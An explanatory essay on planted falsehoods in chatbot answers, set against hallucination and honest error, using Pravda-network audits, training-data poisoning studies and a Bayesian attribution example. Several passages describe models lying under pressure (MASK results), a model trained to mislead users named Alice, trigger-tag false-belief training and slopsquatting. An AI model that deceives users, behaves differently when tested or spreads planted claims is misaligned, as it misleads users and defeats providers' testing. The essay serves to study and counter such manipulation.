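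Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief more directly. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they point towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up much more in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model when its prompt contained a false fact. However, the answers they measured had been written by a different model, trained to go along with such facts. The ordinary model seems to register that a text is false as it processes it, but this doesn't show that it does the same for its own false answers.

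When the ordinary model went along with a false fact, it usually cited the prompt as its source. In a test with 80 facts, it followed the fact in 30 percent of its responses, and in only 8 percent did it do so without citing the prompt. Citing the prompt lets readers see where the claim came from, though they may still believe it.

### Honesty and accuracy

A chatbot that accepts a planted claim and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that many supposed tests of honesty really measure how much a model knows. *The MASK Benchmark*, their alternative, measures honesty and accuracy separately. Under its definitions, a model is accurate if its beliefs are true, and it lies if it states something other than what it believes in order to convince someone.

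Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask neutrally about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count it as a lie when the model contradicts them under pressure. If the answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief to contradict, so the researchers don't count a lie.

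Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. In a wider group of models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate but tended to be less honest. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the clear cases.

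None of this measures how models handle planted text. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that say things like "new evidence suggests X" because these could change what a model believes, as planted pages do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that, in deception experiments generally, a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed its beliefs, in which case its answer would be honest.

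### What would show that a model knows better?

Comparing answers with and without a planted page is therefore not enough. A better experiment would start with a claim that a model consistently rejects, add the planted page, and examine the model's activations while it writes its answer. If the activations still represent the claim as false, and the method used to read them doesn't give the same result for accurate but surprising pages, this would be good evidence that the model is writing something it represents as false.

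Researchers would also need to show that this internal state affects the answer. Thormann describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models were told to lie. In the models' last layers, the patterns for true and false statements swapped places. When the researchers replaced these patterns with ones from honest answers, the models answered honestly. This is evidence that the patterns helped produce the lies. The result may not apply to planted claims, though, because they contain no instruction to lie.

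Even a model that knowingly repeats a falsehood may just be summarising the page, without trying to convince anyone. Thormann suggests checking whether the model represents the user coming to believe something false, and whether disrupting this representation makes the model worse at producing deceptive answers. If both were true, the case for calling the model a deceiver would be much stronger.

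### A model with two answers

A manipulator may also want the planted answer to appear only in certain situations. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. It can answer the same questions correctly for everyone else, so under the MASK scoring rule it would probably count as lying to those users named Alice.

Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model has just learned a response to the name. They compare it with an opossum that plays dead when threatened, which misleads predators without necessarily thinking about what the predators believe. They also suggest a way to investigate such cases, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly isn't fooled, it has probably just learned that whining opens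 the door. Researchers could test the model similarly by having Alice say that she already knows the correct answer. If the model still gives the same wrong answer, it probably isn't trying to change her beliefs.

The model may also accept different claims in different settings. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a special tag containing the relevant fact before each document. They then put new facts in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions as if the new facts were true, without citing the tag, 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent before training. They chose training settings that left the model's answers unchanged when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, the Jacobian lens showed no more sign of disbelief for false facts than for true ones.

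So a model that gives one answer in one setting and the opposite in another may not be hiding anything. Slocum and colleagues saw similar inconsistency without any special tag. The model they trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The tag experiment is limited evidence, since its main model was small and often gave up its claims when users pushed back.

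A manipulator who plants such a two-sided answer may deceive both Alice and the provider. Alice gets the false answer, while engineers who test the model under another name get the correct one and conclude that it is reliable. If the manipulator planned this, the correct answers are part of the deception.

### Deceptive answers without a deceiving speaker

Tarsney's approach avoids these questions about what happens inside the model. Thormann quotes him arguing that a system able to persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The false number would put the passenger in the same danger whether the chatbot believed it or had no beliefs at all. It therefore makes sense to call the answer deceptive, even if we see the chatbot as a victim or a channel.

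The drawback is that Tarsney's definition can apply to any persuasive false answer. If the chatbot misread an old directory and gave the passenger a disconnected number, that answer would be deceptive too, even though nobody had tried to mislead her. Fallis's account of disinformation allows a narrower version. The chatbot's answer can count as deceptive because it contains a number that the fraudsters planted to mislead people, and the librarian's forged map is disinformation for the same kind of reason.

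A chatbot that repeats a planted number is like a librarian who hands over a forged map, even though the chatbot writes a new sentence and the librarian passes on the map itself.

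## How does this differ from hallucination and honest error?

Suppose three passengers ask three chatbots for Lufthansa's support number, and by coincidence they all get the same wrong one. The first chatbot took it from a page that fraudsters planted. The second took it from an old travel guide that was correct until Lufthansa changed its number. The third had no source and made the number up. The passengers see identical answers and end up with the same false belief.

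### One wrong number, three histories

| | Planted number | Outdated number | Invented number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the falsehood begin? | With the fraudsters who wrote it | On a page that used to be right | In the model |
| Did anyone intend it? | Yes | No | No |
| Would removing the source remove it? | Yes, if the system retrieved it and no copies remain. No, if the model learned it in training | Same as for the planted number | No, because there is no source |
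| What happens when someone asks again? | The same wrong number, whenever the system finds the page | Same as for the planted number | Often a different wrong number |
| What repairs it? | Removing or blocking pages, again and again | Correcting the page once | Giving the model a correct source, or training it to admit that it doesn't know |

With both the planted number and the outdated one, a search finds a page about Lufthansa's support line, and the model copies the number into its answer. The difference is whether the people behind the page meant to mislead, so even a perfect understanding of the software wouldn't show whether an answer came from manipulation or honest error. The system produces the invented number differently, because the model writes digits that it hasn't read anywhere.

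Intention does make a practical difference when fixing the error. Whoever runs the travel guide has no reason to put the old number back after correcting it, but fraudsters have a reason to repost theirs after someone removes it.

Asking again is a less reliable test than the table suggests. A planted number can come and go as the system's searches vary, so the passenger might get the fraudsters' number on Monday and the right one on Tuesday. An invented number is more likely to change from one wrong number to another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when his birthday is in autumn.

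But some errors recur without any source. When the researchers asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. If a developer sets a chatbot to pick the most probable word at every step, it may also give everyone the same invented number.

### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to pre-training and to how developers test the finished model.

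They start from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test, if we count it as accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

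V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures the overall error in the model's probabilities. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pre-training also tends to make δ small. So if a model misclassifies 10 percent of the statements, it should produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. If it can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones at all, it misclassifies about half, and nearly everything it writes about birthdays will be false.

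A phone number, like a birthday, can't be worked out from its owner's name, so the model has to have seen it. The researchers show that a model fresh from pre-training should hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This result relies on Alan Turing's idea of using the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many documents mention it. For the same reason, a model is probably less likely to invent a phone number for a large airline than for a village dentist.

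The proof assumes error-free training data, so models would invent things even if nobody had planted a falsehood or left an old page uncorrected. A false answer is therefore not by itself a sign of manipulation.

However, the proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable in finished products. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots don't learn to say this more often because most tests score it no better than a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

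They propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. With a penalty of 9 points, a guess that has probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. A model that does well on such a test answers when it is at least 90 percent sure and otherwise abstains. The mathematics shows which behaviour the scoring rewards. How much hallucination would disappear if developers adopted it is a separate question, which they could answer only by trying.

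Abstaining when unsure would do little about a planted number, because a model that has just read several pages giving the same number has grounds for confidence. Retrieval, another common remedy, can even make planting easier. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, part of a list of AI security risks from a non-profit foundation, puts retrieval first among its measures against false output, though it specifies "trusted external databases". A chatbot that searches the open web may instead repeat whatever number it finds for the dentist, even if it no longer invents one.

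### Is a chatbot indifferent to truth?

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT neither lies nor hallucinates when it produces false claims. They call its output bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A job applicant who talks fluently about a book he hasn't read is bullshitting in this sense. He may get the book right, and he may not mind whether the interviewer believes any particular claim about it, but he wants to be taken for someone giving a considered opinion. Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*).

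Hicks and colleagues argue that a program like ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that looks as if it states facts. They think the choice of word matters because descriptions of a technology, even metaphorical ones, shape how policymakers and the public understand it.

A reply on a Springer Nature community site, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent. On this view, critics should look at how the system works, and the danger is that it simulates expertise without logical grounding. The objection has force because Frankfurt's bullshitter is trying to do something, which requires being an agent. A defender could define bullshit as indifference to the truth, with no attempt to deceive, but that would stretch the word a long way, since it would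 also cover fortune cookies.

Chatbots also probably aren't indifferent to truth in every respect. Developers reward right answers in training, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations contain information about whether its answers are accurate. They compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in an exam. That student is bullshitting only about the questions he can't answer. If the comparison holds, "bullshit" describes the invented phone number much better than it describes an answer about Einstein's birthday.

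Even if Hicks and colleagues are right about the system, someone may still have intended the false answer. Suppose the receptionist who reads a guest the number on the fraudster's card doesn't care whether it is correct. The fraudster still deceives the guest about the number, while the receptionist misrepresents only how much care she has taken. The same can be true of a chatbot's answer, and a manipulator has good reason to prefer an intermediary that doesn't check.

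But we can't use the bullshit label to identify which of the three numbers was planted. If the label applies to the system at all, it applies to all three numbers and to a correct number as well, since Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false.

### What people mean by "hallucination"

Many people use "hallucination" for more than falsehoods without a source. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forerunner of Kalai and colleagues' paper, quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". All three phone numbers fit this definition, because it covers only the answer and not how it came about.

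Kalai and colleagues also define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and they note a common alternative that covers only output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The planted number has such a basis, so the alternative excludes it. Under their own definition, false training data can cause hallucinations. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the factors behind hallucinations and other errors, and cite three studies in which models repeated mistakes from their training data. One is the experiment by Alber and colleagues, who deliberately put medical misinformation into the data. The definition therefore puts a planted claim in the same class as a birthday that the model made up.

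This broad usage is reasonable for measuring how often a product is wrong, since the passenger gets a wrong number in each case. It becomes a problem when people need to decide what to do next. A passenger who hears that the chatbot "hallucinated" has no reason to suspect a crime, and the provider may spend months working on the model when it should be blocking pages. The trade press has not settled on a vocabulary either. A March 2026 Security Boulevard article headlined "AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers" has tags that include "fraudulent calls", "AI limitations" and "misinformation".

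### How catalogues of AI risk file the three numbers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with such errors in two documents. One is its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide for organisations. According to *NIST AI 600-1*, a set of unofficial notes on the profile, its twelve risk categories include confabulation, information integrity and information security. The invented number belongs under confabulation, which is roughly what others call hallucination. The planted number could fall under information integrity, because it is false content, or under information security, because planting it is an attack. The outdated number has no obvious place among these three.

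The other document is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and, as its title indicates, also covers ways to mitigate them. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list its 2025 edition. Of the three, only the planted number involves an attacker.

OWASP's list sorts some risks by cause and others by result, so a single answer can fall under several headings. In the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, the planted number could come under Data and Model Poisoning, the fifth entry. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that this entry covers tampering at any stage from pre-training to retrieval. But CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* puts poisoned documents in a retrieval system under the ninth entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. If the planted page contains a hidden command, the case also belongs under Prompt Injection, the first entry.

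However the wrong number arose, it also counts as Misinformation, the seventh entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes this as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision or an automated process. Its causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources. A current source would have prevented the outdated number, and an authoritative source would have prevented the planted one. The model that invented its number needed a correct source of any kind.

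For the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom by votes, the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This is good evidence that wrong output does more damage than practitioners assume, but it does not show how often somebody planted the falsehood, because OWASP defines the entry by the output, whatever its cause.

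*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes an MIT database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. The database has separate fields for whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use. The planted number would count as human-caused and intentional, and the invented number as AI-caused and unintentional. Fraudsters who plant a number by poisoning training data act before the model is in use, while those who target retrieval can act afterwards.

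The outdated number is harder to classify, because a person neglected the page and an AI repeated the number. The AI Incident Database, which classifies real events with MIT's scheme, allows "other" as an answer for both the cause and the intention. Even the planted number doesn't fit the scheme perfectly, because misleading the passenger took both a human and an AI.

MIT's scheme also sorts risks by subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions 24 subdomains, including "False or misleading information", which would suit the outdated and invented numbers. The planted number more likely belongs under "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", a subdomain in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. To choose between them, whoever files the case has to know where the number came from, and the passenger's complaint won't include that.

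### Mixed cases

Many false answers contain errors with different causes. If a chatbot gives the fraudsters' phone number and adds invented opening hours, the number is planted and the hours are a hallucination, so it makes more sense to classify each claim than the whole answer. Repeating the question may help to distinguish the two errors, because the number should stay the same while the hours change. Removing the planted page doesn't distinguish them, because without the number nothing would prompt the model to give opening hours.

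A chatbot can also make a mistake when its source is correct. An airline's contact page might list one number for bookings and another for lost luggage, and the model might mix them up. This is an honest error in reading the source. Some researchers would call it an "intrinsic" hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues explain as output that contradicts the prompt. The term fits because the retrieved page is part of the prompt. Deleting the page would stop the mistake even though the page is accurate, so an investigator who relied on that test alone could wrongly blame the airline's website.

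The right fix for misreading is often a better model. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds partly because it processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Working through the answer this way would not reveal that a planted phone number belongs to a fraudster.

Satire is hard to classify for a different reason. A humorist who invents a Lufthansa hotline for passengers who miss their luggage emotionally is knowingly publishing something false, as the fraudsters do, but wants readers to see the joke. If a chatbot presents the hotline as real, it has made an honest error, as Gemini did with Ariana Grande's joke about Lady Gaga's age. The case is different if the humorist removes the signs of a joke in the hope that a chatbot will take it as fact. Germain came closer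 to this when he added "this is not satire" to his hot-dog page.

Sometimes the model invents something that a criminal later exploits. OWASP's 2025 entry describes attackers who test coding assistants to find out which nonexistent software packages the assistants often recommend. The attackers then publish malicious software under those names, and programmers who follow the assistant's advice install it. According to HackerDNA, OWASP calls this "slopsquatting". The attack depends on the model repeating the same hallucination, since a name it invents only once would be useless to an attacker.

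Something similar could happen with phone numbers. If a chatbot kept inventing the same number for Lufthansa, a fraudster could register it and wait for calls. He would not have planted the number or caused the passenger's initial belief that it was Lufthansa's. On the traditional definition, he would deceive her only once he answered the phone and claimed to work for the airline. The same would be true of a fraudster who took over the number in the old travel guide. In both cases a criminal profits from the chatbot's answer, but the answer is still a hallucination or an honest error.

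## How can investigators tell whether a false answer was planted?

A wrong phone number looks the same whether or not someone planted it, so an investigator has to trace the answer to a source, and then the source to the people behind it. Researchers have tried this with the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, but still disagree about how much the network has affected chatbots.

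### A network with hardly any readers

The network, whose name is Russian for "truth", copies all its content from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram. It translates this material automatically and posts it on sites for particular countries, languages and politicians. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

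A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network was writing for machines. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), called the technique LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk in the hope that large language models will absorb or cite it. The network's sites had no search function, pictures overlapped the text, and home pages sometimes wouldn't scroll. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Yet the researchers estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. If so few people read them, the intended audience may be the programs that collect pages for search engines and training data.

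The estimate is rough because the researchers counted two days of articles on ten of the network's 97 sites and scaled up. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the 2,134 articles they counted. But the true figure is probably higher, since the sample left out the US site, which alone published 3,474 articles in two days.

It is harder to infer an intention from low readership. The American Sunlight Project offered two other motives, which could both apply. The network might be trying to saturate the web so that people and reference works such as Wikipedia pick up its stories, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. The low readership may also just reflect poor website design, since cheap automation tends to produce bad websites whatever their purpose, and a contractor paid by the article has no reason to fix faulty scrolling. The American Sunlight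 Project's report also treats the network's appearance in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, as evidence of intent. But NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

The researchers didn't test any chatbots, but when the American Sunlight Project announced the report, it said the network's content was likely already flooding training data.

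The propagandist John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now works in Moscow, has stated the aim openly. He told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have spread his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't name him as one of their operators. He has also claimed that his own websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to Australian reporting quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). It is unclear what that percentage measures, and a propagandist has good reason to exaggerate his success.

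### One answer in three

In an audit published for NewsGuard in March, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They used three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true, and a "malign" one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and the rest gave no real answer, according to the full version, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

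Some individual answers are good evidence that the network's pages reached users. When the auditors asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited Pravda articles. The claim came from a video that another Russian operation had staged. An ordinary person could easily have asked that question.

The overall figure is much less informative. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that chatbots recycled the network's arguments "a third of the time". That rate applies only to prompts about 15 hand-picked false claims, and one in three of those prompts was written to get a false answer. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three prompt styles, so readers can't work out the rate for people who ask in good faith.

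A chatbot can also repeat a claim that Pravda has published without getting it from Pravda. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55 percent) were false, but only 56 linked to the network's false stories, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. At least 95 of the false answers therefore did not link to these stories. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. Other false answers may have come from RT, from the Telegram channels that Pravda copies, or from a model that accepted the premise of a leading question.

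The audit also had no comparison group. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the company's regular monthly test, found that eleven chatbots repeated false claims about the news 30.9 percent of the time, close to the audit's 33 percent. The comparison is loose because the two sets of claims may overlap and the chatbots differed slightly. But if the rates are in fact similar, the 33 percent may mostly reflect how readily chatbots repeated any false claim. A better test would pair each Pravda claim with an equally obscure falsehood that the network never carried.

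Alongside the audit, NewsGuard also began selling a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations. That commercial interest is a good reason to want the full set of prompts and answers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed on Pravda claims 24 percent of the time, counting both false answers and non-answers. By the same measure, the failure rate in the March audit was about 52 percent. The companies may have improved their products, or the questions may have been easier.

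Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that some chatbots in the May test no longer cited Pravda sites but repeated Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites. Sadeghi concludes that how thoroughly a story saturates the web matters more than any one source. This also makes it harder to tell what the Pravda network contributed, because the chatbots could apparently give similar false answers without it.

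### One answer in twenty

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about broad claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely followed details in Pravda's stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

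Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting the false claim in 13.5 percent of its answers in both cities, but it hardly ever cited Pravda. Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Investigators therefore can't reliably measure how often a chatbot misinforms people by counting citations, or Pravda's influence by counting false answers.

Fourteen of the Pravda citations came in reply to NewsGuard's narrow questions. The other twenty came in reply to questions about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and these questions matched details in Pravda stories. None came in reply to questions about the three broad claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, meaning topics on which they could find little else, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

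They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for failing to distinguish claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, but it counted a false claim as repeated even when the chatbot added a caveat urging caution.

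Their own study is small, as they acknowledge. The 416 answers came from 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a different choice of questions could have changed the 5 percent a lot. They asked only in English, while Sadeghi mentions tests in which chatbots were particularly prone to citing Pravda in languages with fewer reliable sources online, such as Finnish and Danish. They ran everything on one day, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report came out, so the companies had had time to deal with the examples in it.

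An informal test later that year has the same problem. Alena Radina, a researcher at UTS, gave ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's prompts, including the one about the effigy. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina describes the test as anecdotal, and NewsGuard had been publicising both claims for eight months by the time she ran it.

The 33 percent and 5 percent figures come from different questions, chatbots, dates and scoring rules, so they don't contradict each other. Neither is an estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters a planted claim.

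### Has the network reached training data?

Investigators can't tell this from the two audits, because a chatbot that searches the web may have found a claim only seconds before repeating it. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

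Common Crawl saves roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, so 40,000 pages would be one in 50,000 even if they were all in the same release. They could still make up much of a model's training data on a subject that few other sites cover. DFRLab predicts that they will almost certainly skew future models' answers and cites the 250-document study, although that study planted gibberish rather than claims.

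The researchers tested what a model had memorised by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it write the rest. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Its training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether the Pravda network had reached any model. But the model reproduced an RT article from January 2023 almost word for word. The article repeated a false Kremlin story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year.

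This is good evidence that Russian propaganda has got into a large model's training data, but it isn't evidence of grooming. RT has millions of visitors a month and was probably writing for them. If so, the article was disinformation for human readers that ended up in the training data, and nobody planted it to change a chatbot's answers. The test also doesn't show that a chatbot built on this model would tell a user that the story is true, since a model can also complete a well-known fairy tale.

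A model won't necessarily reproduce a page that is in the archive. In 2023, Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site that belonged to Doppelgänger, a different Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of their content. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or each one may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it. Most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were saved empty because their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do.

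Pravda's pages are much easier for machines to read. This fits the grooming theory, but a directory for crawlers is also normal on any site whose owners want it to appear in search results.

### Are data voids and manipulation rival explanations?

Alyukov and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that chatbot references to Kremlin disinformation reflect "information gaps, not manipulation". But a gap explains only why a chatbot used a false page, and whoever wrote the page may still have meant to mislead.

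Sometimes the same person creates both the falsehood and the gap. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that the attack had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's Defence Command denied that any such instructor existed. According to Sadeghi, the name had previously been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America. Because the pilot didn't exist, nobody else had written about him, so anyone who searched for him would find mainly the false story. Several chatbots repeated it as fact. Germain's hot-dog championship worked in much the same way.

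Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target data voids on purpose. They doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. If the network wanted to exploit voids, they argue, it would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network could exploit voids on purpose without knowing where they are, because if it publishes millions of articles, some will fill voids.

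They also argue that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda in reply to all kinds of questions, not just narrow ones. That would be true if the campaign were powerful enough to compete with Reuters and Wikipedia, but a weaker campaign would succeed only where it had little competition, which is the pattern they found. Their results are therefore good evidence that Pravda has not broadly changed what chatbots say about the war, but much weaker evidence that nobody is trying to change it.

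Which explanation one emphasises matters because they suggest different remedies. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to warn about data voids and to work with news organisations to fill them. This should help with neglected subjects, whoever wrote the bad pages. But it would be slow to help with Jepp Hansen, an invented pilot, because journalists have to hear of him before they can report that he doesn't exist. Blocking known propaganda sites works faster, but new sites can still fill the gap. The researchers also warn that exaggerating foreign manipulation helps propagandists justify their budgets and can make people distrust reliable news.

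### What agreement between chatbots can show

Audits like these start with claims known to be propaganda and count how often chatbots repeat them. An investigator with a complaint from the public has to work backward from a false answer to its probable origin.

Suppose three chatbots give the same wrong phone number for Lufthansa. Before learning that they agree, an investigator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a wrong number is a hallucination, a 30 percent chance that it comes from an honest mistake in a source, and a 10 percent chance that someone planted it. Three models would rarely hallucinate the same digits, so the investigator puts the chance of agreement at 2 percent if the number is a hallucination. If it comes from a page that all three can find, the chance is 80 percent, whether the page is outdated or fraudulent. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

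To apply Bayes' rule, investigators multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. They then divide each product by the sum of the products, here 0.332, so that the results add up to one.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that three chatbots agree | Product | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
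| Honest mistake in a source | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.72 |
| Planted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.24 |

Agreement among the chatbots nearly rules out hallucination. It more than doubles the probability that the false answer was planted, but an honest mistake is still three times as likely as planting, as it was at the start. Asking seven more chatbots wouldn't change that ratio, because a shared source produces agreement whatever its author intended.

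The low figure for hallucination depends on the kind of answer. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the false answers they found probably weren't hallucinations, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims and different chatbots are unlikely to invent the same thing. That argument is good for a phone number but weaker when the question already contains the claim, because any chatbot that goes along with the question will give the same false answer. If the chance of agreement under hallucination were 0.5 instead of 0.02, hallucination would still be the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.48. Investigators should therefore look for shared details that weren't in the question, such as a name or a date.

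To tell planting from honest error, the investigator needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose the wrong number appeared within two days on forty websites that looked unrelated, but one company had registered them all. The investigator might put the probability of this at 0.6 if someone planted the number and 0.05 otherwise. The probability of planting then rises to about 0.79, while that of honest error falls to 0.20 and that of hallucination to 0.01.

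### Who published the page, and when?

An archived copy of Lufthansa's website could help show whether the airline ever used the phone number. If it did, a travel guide that still lists the number is probably just out of date. If it didn't, investigators can ask who owns the line and where the number first appeared online. They can also write to the page's publisher and see whether the page gets corrected.

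Evidence of who paid for a website can be even better. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a website for a supposed US think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them in two days and none with a named author. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who wrote about the operation, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* called the operation an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

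The missing names and the large batch of reports would prove little by themselves, since many honest organisations publish unsigned reports and a new website may go online with a lot of old material. Together with the payments, they make planting much more likely than careless publishing. But this evidence concerns the site's purpose, and doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers because of the reports, or that the reports were false, since an argument can be one-sided without containing a false statement.

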